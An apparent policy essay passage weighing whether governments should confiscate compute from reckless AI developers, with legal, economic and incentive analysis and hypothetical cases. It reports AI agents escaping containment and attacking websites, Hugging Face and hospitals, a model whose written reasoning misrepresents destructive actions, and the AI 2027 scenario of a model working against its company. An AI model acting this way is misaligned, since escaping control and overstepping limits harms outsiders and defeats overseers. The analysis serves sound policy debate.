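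Suppose Montana officials wanted to close a data centre after a customer's agents had attacked a hospital. Protecting patients would easily count as a compelling interest. The officials would still have to explain why they needed to close the whole site instead of suspending one customer, and they would probably lose if the provider had already cut that customer off. The law would not protect the attack itself, because hacking a hospital is not a lawful purpose. The law also lists several compelling interests, including preventing fraud and dealing with nuisances caused by a data centre's physical infrastructure, such as noise.

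The American Legislative Exchange Council, which writes model bills for conservative state lawmakers, has published its own version. Legislators in Ohio proposed a similar statute in 2025, and some in New Hampshire proposed adding a right to compute to the state constitution. A constitutional right would be harder for legislators to undo than a statute, which they can repeal or limit with a later statute that makes an exception for dangerous AI.

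None of these measures would stop a federal agency. Montana's law applies to state and local government, and the US Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over state law. The Supreme Court held in McCulloch v. Maryland (1819) that states cannot obstruct lawful federal operations. If Congress authorised marshals to seize a data centre in Montana, its owner could invoke the federal constitutional rules on hearings, compensation and fines, but not the state's right to compute. The Montana law also would not prevent a California judge from ordering a San Francisco developer to stop using machines in Montana.

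## Whether recklessness justifies confiscation

Even if a government can lawfully take a developer's compute, it still needs a good reason to do so. The strongest argument for taking it from a company with reckless leaders has five premises:

1. The developer's conduct puts people outside the company at grave risk.
2. Its leaders were reckless and will probably remain so.
3. Fines, lawsuits and new managers would not solve the problem.
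4. Removing the compute would lower the total risk, including the risk from other developers.
5. The authority making the decision will act fairly.

The argument depends on all five premises. If only the fourth were false, for example, the company might deserve to lose its machines, but confiscating them would not make anyone safer.

### What people have called for

Few people have asked for forfeiture. In *Pause OpenAI, now*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) wrote that Congress or the White House should shut OpenAI down "at least for a while" if it was going to keep incidents secret. He suggested a model like receivership, with an outsider in charge until the company had fixed its main problems. He also said he would not trust OpenAI until it replaced Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, another of its leaders. None of these measures would transfer ownership of OpenAI's chips. Five days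 later, in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, he called for a public boycott, which needs no government action.

Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, told the journalist Ezra Klein in September that if AI labs could not contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down" (Dellinger, 2026, *Jensen Huang Says if AI Companies Can't Contain Their Models*). But Huang thinks labs can contain them, and he did not propose seizing anything. He stressed that chief executives have the power to hold back an unsafe product, and he also backed auditors (Dina, 2026, *'Don't ship the product'*). Huang has a financial interest in keeping the labs open because he sells them chips.

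Trump's adviser David Sacks wants developers to slow down voluntarily if they are worried. He objects to exempting them from antitrust law or creating an approval process for models, because he thinks product liability and market pressure already discipline them (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) proposes using the Defense Production Act to nationalise the AI companies without paying their owners. The Act no longer allows requisition, so his plan would need a new law, and paying nothing would probably violate the Takings Clause. Ackerman would confiscate machines from careful developers as well as reckless ones, because he sees private control of such a dangerous technology as a threat to popular sovereignty.

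| Who | What they want | Who would control the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Marcus | Stop OpenAI temporarily and replace its leaders | An outside manager, for a time |
| Huang | Developers hold back unsafe products, and labs close if they cannot contain experiments | He did not say |
| Sacks | Developers slow down voluntarily and remain liable for harm | The developers |
| Ackerman | The state takes over AI companies without payment | The state |

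### Whether outsiders face a grave risk

Some of the best support for the first premise comes from the industry. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked for strict limits on the same day. Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, wrote in September that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. He added that the company did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe.

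Sacks told CBS News that the fear is "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) suggests that the companies may simply want rules that keep out new competitors. Hubinger's estimate also covers the whole field over ten years, not the risk from one company's next test.

However, the premise does not require a risk of extinction. Marcus is not very worried about extinction and thinks good security practices could probably have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. He still puts the chance of a major cyber incident attributable to OpenAI within a year at over 50%. He gives no method for this personal estimate, but it concerns a kind of danger relevant to the premise, since agents that can break into an AI company's servers by mistake might also break into a hospital's.

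A law would have to say how much danger counts as grave. Ackerman reports that a draft bill backed by Anthropic would let regulators block a model that risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage. A company can still be liable for harm too small to trigger a ban, so he is unfair to describe this as permission to hurt up to 50 people. But both thresholds are much higher than those in the AI Kill Switch Act.

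### Whether the leaders are reckless and will stay that way

The best evidence that leaders will be reckless again is that they have already ignored a warning. Marcus cites a report by the journalist Shakeel Hashim that OpenAI agents hijacked a German website and turned it into a message board for other agents. Company officials had reportedly known about this for weeks and kept it quiet. Marcus also criticises OpenAI for releasing GPT-6 Astra even though the company's own data showed that the model's written reasoning was a less reliable guide to what it was doing, particularly for destructive actions.

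Neither example proves recklessness. Officials may have delayed an announcement while they investigated, and hiding an incident from the public is different from failing to fix it. The release of Astra does look like a deliberate decision to accept a risk, but a court would still have to decide whether OpenAI had a good enough reason. Brockman said the White House had vetted the model and approved its release. If that is true, the government would find it awkward to argue later that the risk was unjustifiable.

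Developers often defend taking a risk by saying that a less careful company would take it if they didn't. This could be a good reason if it were true, since a dangerous technology is safer with a careful developer. But every company can say this about its rivals, and if the claim were accepted without proof, no company would have to stop. A judge should ask for evidence that the rival is close behind and less careful, and that staying ahead would change what the rival does.

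The second premise is also a prediction, and people sometimes learn from disasters. After the July attack, OpenAI announced tighter network controls and faster alerts. Officials can check whether such changes are real by looking at what managers did after the first warning, including whether they told the victims, closed the route the agents had used, and tested the repair before starting again.

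Huang calls safety an engineering problem that developers can solve by isolating their systems, 董 reports in *黄仁勋：AI“末日论”太过火，安全问题可以靠工程解决*, an article on a Chinese financial site. If he is right, a company whose agents keep escaping has little excuse. But if isolation isn't enough, careful leaders will lose control of their models too, and replacing reckless leaders will remove less of the danger.

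### Punishment or prevention

Confiscation is a poor punishment for reckless executives. Much of the harm falls on shareholders, lenders and staff who may not have known about the recklessness, while the executives can leave with their fortunes intact. Prison, personal fines or a ban from the industry would punish the guilty more directly.

Confiscation is better justified as prevention. On that view, recklessness matters as evidence of what the company will do next, which is how the NRC treated the managers' conduct at Peach Bottom. The government should therefore return the machines, or lift its restrictions, once the danger has passed.

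If the danger is already grave, officials should not have to prove recklessness before they stop a model. Patients in a hospital under attack are in the same danger whether the developer was careless or unlucky. Permanently confiscating computing power should require that proof, because a careful owner has done nothing to deserve the loss.

The harder question is whether recklessness justifies confiscation when nobody has been hurt. In Reason, Schlangen objects that the Sanders–Casar bill would ban systems for what they could do, whether or not they had caused harm. Yet the law punishes drunk drivers who get home safely, because they put others at risk. Waiting for harm makes even less sense if the first accident could be catastrophic.

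The comparison with drunk driving also suggests some restraint. Police stop the driver and a court may suspend the licence, but the state usually doesn't keep the car after a first offence. Decades of crash records show how dangerous a given level of alcohol is, but nobody has similar records for training runs. A law that allows intervention before any harm occurs should therefore name specific conduct. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* would similarly limit intervention to development activities that could cause serious and irreversible harm.

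### Whether weaker measures would be enough

Sacks and Huang both expect liability to keep developers careful. Huang told Klein that possible civil and criminal liability gives chief executives a strong reason not to release a dangerous product. According to Constantin, the European Union treats standalone software as a product under strict liability from 9 December 2026, so injured people do not have to prove negligence.

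Liability should work fairly well for accidents a company can afford. It works badly for catastrophes, because a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose that a developer worth $850 billion, Florida's figure for OpenAI, is considering a training run with a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion of damage:

Expected damage: 1% × $5 trillion = $50 billion

Most the developer can expect to pay: 1% × $850 billion = $8.5 billion

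The developer would bear 17% of the expected damage. If it expected to earn $20 billion from the run, its shareholders would gain on average, even though society as a whole would lose $30 billion. Product liability is also poorly suited to harm that begins in an internal test, as the Hugging Face attack did.

Replacing the managers is a more serious alternative to confiscation. It is cheaper, does not disrupt the provider or its customers, and worked at Peach Bottom when combined with a shutdown. Karpf (2026) explains in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* why it might not be enough. He agrees with Dario Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, and doubts that the industry should police itself. New managers would answer to the same investors and face the same rivals as the old ones.

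If incentives are the main problem, confiscation does not solve it, because whoever gets the chips next may be under the same pressure. A court could instead order a developer to change how it spends its money. According to 董, Huang says Nvidia puts 80% of its research and development into checking its designs, while AI labs put about 80% into making models more capable. Huang thinks the labs should gradually reverse that ratio. A company could cheat by relabelling ordinary research as safety work, so an order would have to specify particular tests and repairs.

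The third premise is therefore convincing in only a few cases. The clearest would be those in which a company had already defied a court order, or its owners kept reappointing managers who ignored warnings.

### Whether rivals would take over the work

If a developer lost its compute, its customers could switch to another company's model and its researchers could take jobs elsewhere. It might also rent new machines itself. Whether the total risk falls depends on how much of the work moves and how safely the new company does it. In a simple model, the risk falls if:

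s × B < A

where s is the share of the work that moves, A is the reckless developer's risk per unit of work, and B is its rivals' risk.

Suppose that 80% of the developer's work moves to rivals after confiscation. If the rivals do that work with a third of the risk, about 27% of the original risk remains. If they are no safer, 80% remains. If they use the opportunity to build a more powerful model with twice the risk, the total rises to 160% of the original.

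Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, but under the model, officials would need evidence that the developer was clearly worse than the companies likely to replace it. The incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google make that harder to establish. A shortage of chips helps the government's case, because rivals with full data centres cannot quickly take over a large training programme.

Some of the work might also move abroad. In *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, an American company called OpenBrain suspects its best model of working against it, but the company's leaders hesitate to stop the model because a Chinese rival is only two months behind. An American government would face the same pressure, but it would have less reason to hesitate to confiscate one reckless company's computing power if other American developers were equally advanced.

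### Where the compute would go

| Destination | Effect on risk | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Left idle | Falls while the machines are off | The rent is lost and the chips age |
| Destroyed | Falls until someone buys replacements | Wastes equipment that is harmless without the model |
| Sold or rented to rivals | Depends on how careful they are | May speed up the remaining competitors |
| Used by the state | Depends on what the state does with it | Gives officials a reason to confiscate more |

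Leaving machines idle is safest in the short term, but very expensive. 董 reports Huang's claim that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $50 billion to build and can bring in $40–50 billion a year in rent. If he is right, leaving it idle for a year would lose almost as much as it cost to build. However, Huang sells the chips and may be optimistic about what they earn.

Selling the chips could raise money for victims, though a sale to another frontier developer might recreate the danger. A court could require the buyer to use the chips for other work for a few years, such as running existing models for hospitals. Rented chips would normally go back to the provider, which could immediately rent them to another AI developer unless the court prohibited it.

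*AI 2027* illustrates what could happen if the government chose who received confiscated computing power. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the scenario was the group's best guess at each point about what would probably happen next. In the scenario, the White House makes a contingency plan to use the Defense Production Act to take data centres from trailing American companies and give them to OpenBrain, which would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's compute from 20% to 50%. The trailing companies would lose their data centres because they were behind, and the scenario does not suggest that they had been reckless.

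In one of the scenario's two endings, the competitors have merged into OpenBrain, which has five times as much compute as its Chinese rival. OpenBrain pauses to build a safer model, loses its lead, and slowly regains it thanks to the extra compute. The transfer gives OpenBrain time for safety work, but it also rewards the company that had lost control of its model. A government that wanted to win a race would probably make the same choice, because the company closest to a dangerous breakthrough is also the one best able to use more chips. Confiscation for recklessness would need a rule to keep the chips from simply going to the fastest developer.

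### The precedent

The fifth premise is the hardest to defend. Almost every leading developer has said publicly that AI could be catastrophic but has kept building it, so an official could call any of them reckless and pursue the one he disliked most. Political retaliation is a realistic worry after Anthropic's two disputes with the government in 2026. Rozenshtein described the June order as "standardless" and based on disputed facts and personality conflicts.

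Competitors would have their own reasons to encourage confiscation. In *AI 2027*, the trailing companies start lobbying for rules to slow OpenBrain once they realise they cannot catch up. They would lobby even harder if they might be able to buy its chips afterwards.

Adam Thierer argues in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that every major technological revolution eventually brings calls for political control or even government ownership, always justified by goals such as safety and jobs. That history is a good reason to be sceptical, but it does not show that such calls are always wrong. In 1946 Congress gave the government ownership of the country's fissionable material, the fuel for nuclear weapons and reactors, and did not allow private ownership until 1964.

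Concentrated power is a particular danger with AI because a few people could control a very large amount of intelligent labour. After the merger in *AI 2027*, a committee of five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the president, oversees the most powerful AI. A few people in the project fantasise about using it to take over the world. The committee must decide how much the AI may help candidates in a presidential election. Members can read one another's conversations with the AI, which makes secret plots harder but doesn't protect the public if the whole committee agrees.

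Doing nothing also sets a precedent. If a company hides a serious incident and keeps all its compute, its competitors learn that they can gain by hiding incidents too. Inaction rewards recklessness, because developers that stop to fix problems fall behind those that don't.

The government can intervene even without a confiscation law. In a crisis, officials will use whatever statute they can find, as they did when they issued the June order. Sacks defended that order, though he later opposed a formal approval process. A company is better off under a published standard with a right of appeal than under an improvised order from an official who dislikes the company.

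Several safeguards would make abuse less likely. Investigators would have to prove specific conduct to a judge and explain what they had done about other developers that behaved the same way. Neither the agency bringing the case nor a competitor that had lobbied for it could receive the chips. The government would also publish what it checks before it clears a new model. Marcus complains that nobody outside the White House knows what those checks are. These measures would not stop a determined president with a compliant court. That is a strong reason to prefer temporary restrictions, which a later government can reverse more easily than a transfer of ownership.

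### Whether developers would hide incidents

A company that fears confiscation has a reason to keep quiet. If it cares only about money, it will hide an incident when:

p × H < R

where p is the chance that someone finds out, H is what the company then loses, and R is what it loses by reporting.

Suppose the government confiscates a company's $3 billion cluster after any serious escape, and the company has a 30% chance of being caught if it hides one. Hiding an escape costs $0.9 billion on average and reporting it costs $3 billion, so the company hides it. If a company that reports promptly faces only $300 million in repairs and lost time, reporting is cheaper as long as the chance of being caught is above 10%.

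The threat of confiscation can encourage honesty, but only if the law is much more lenient with companies that report problems than with those that conceal them. Aviation offers a partial model. American pilots can usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation if they report it within ten days to a system run by NASA. The protection does not cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations.

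An AI law would need similar exceptions to leniency, or a reckless developer could confess after every escape and carry on. Leniency might cover a first incident, provided the company stopped the test and closed the escape route, but it should not cover a second escape by the same route.

Executives' interests also differ from their company's. A manager who would lose their job over a report may hide the incident even when reporting it would save the company billions. Legal protection and rewards for employees who report incidents would make hidden ones more likely to be discovered. The law would also have to require companies to monitor for escaped agents, because they can't report escapes they haven't detected.

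### Three test cases

All three developers below are hypothetical.

| | Concealed repeat offender | Candid first offender | Careful developer with a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grave risk to outsiders? | Yes | Until it fixes the fault | Yes, if the model runs or leaks |
| Reckless leaders, likely to remain so? | Yes | Probably not | No |
| Weaker measures inadequate? | Possibly | No | No, if it obeys a halt |
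| Lower total risk without its compute? | Yes, if its rivals are safer | Doubtful | Only slightly |
| Fair decision likely? | Easier, with written evidence | Hard to justify taking anything | Difficult, because experts may disagree |
| Suitable response | Stop the tests, remove the managers and appoint a receiver | Compensation and supervised repairs | Halt the model and secure its weights |

In the case of the concealed repeat offender, a developer's agents escape during a hacking test. An engineer tells managers in writing how the agents got out. The managers hide the incident and run the test again without changes, and this time agents shut down a hospital's records. This is the strongest case for taking control of the developer's computing power, because there is direct evidence of what the leaders knew and how they respond to a warning.

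Even here, a court should appoint a receiver and investigate the board before it considers forfeiture. If the directors knew nothing and quickly dismissed the managers, the company could eventually get its compute back. If they approved the cover-up or defied the receiver, the court would have good reason to withhold the compute for much longer and to make the company sell any chips it owns.

The candid first offender is a company where an engineer gives the same warning and an impatient manager ignores it. After the agents escape, the chief executive stops all similar tests, calls the victims that day and gives investigators the records. The manager was reckless and the company should pay for the damage, but its leaders have given strong evidence that they will not let it happen again. Confiscating the company's compute would mainly discourage other companies from telling victims when something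 similar happens.

The careful developer isolates its tests, pays outsiders to check them, and discovers that its new model can disable hospital networks, but finds no reliable way to prevent this. If it shelves the model, officials need only make sure the weights are secure. If it sincerely believes the model is safe enough to release and officials have strong evidence that it isn't, they should be able to block the release without calling the developer reckless. The developer could still use its chips for other work.

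A good record would not protect a developer's leaders indefinitely. If they understood the danger posed by a model and then trained a stronger version without a better way to control it, they would be consciously taking a substantial risk. They might argue that a less careful rival was about to build the same thing, and the court would have to decide whether that was true and whether it justified the risk.
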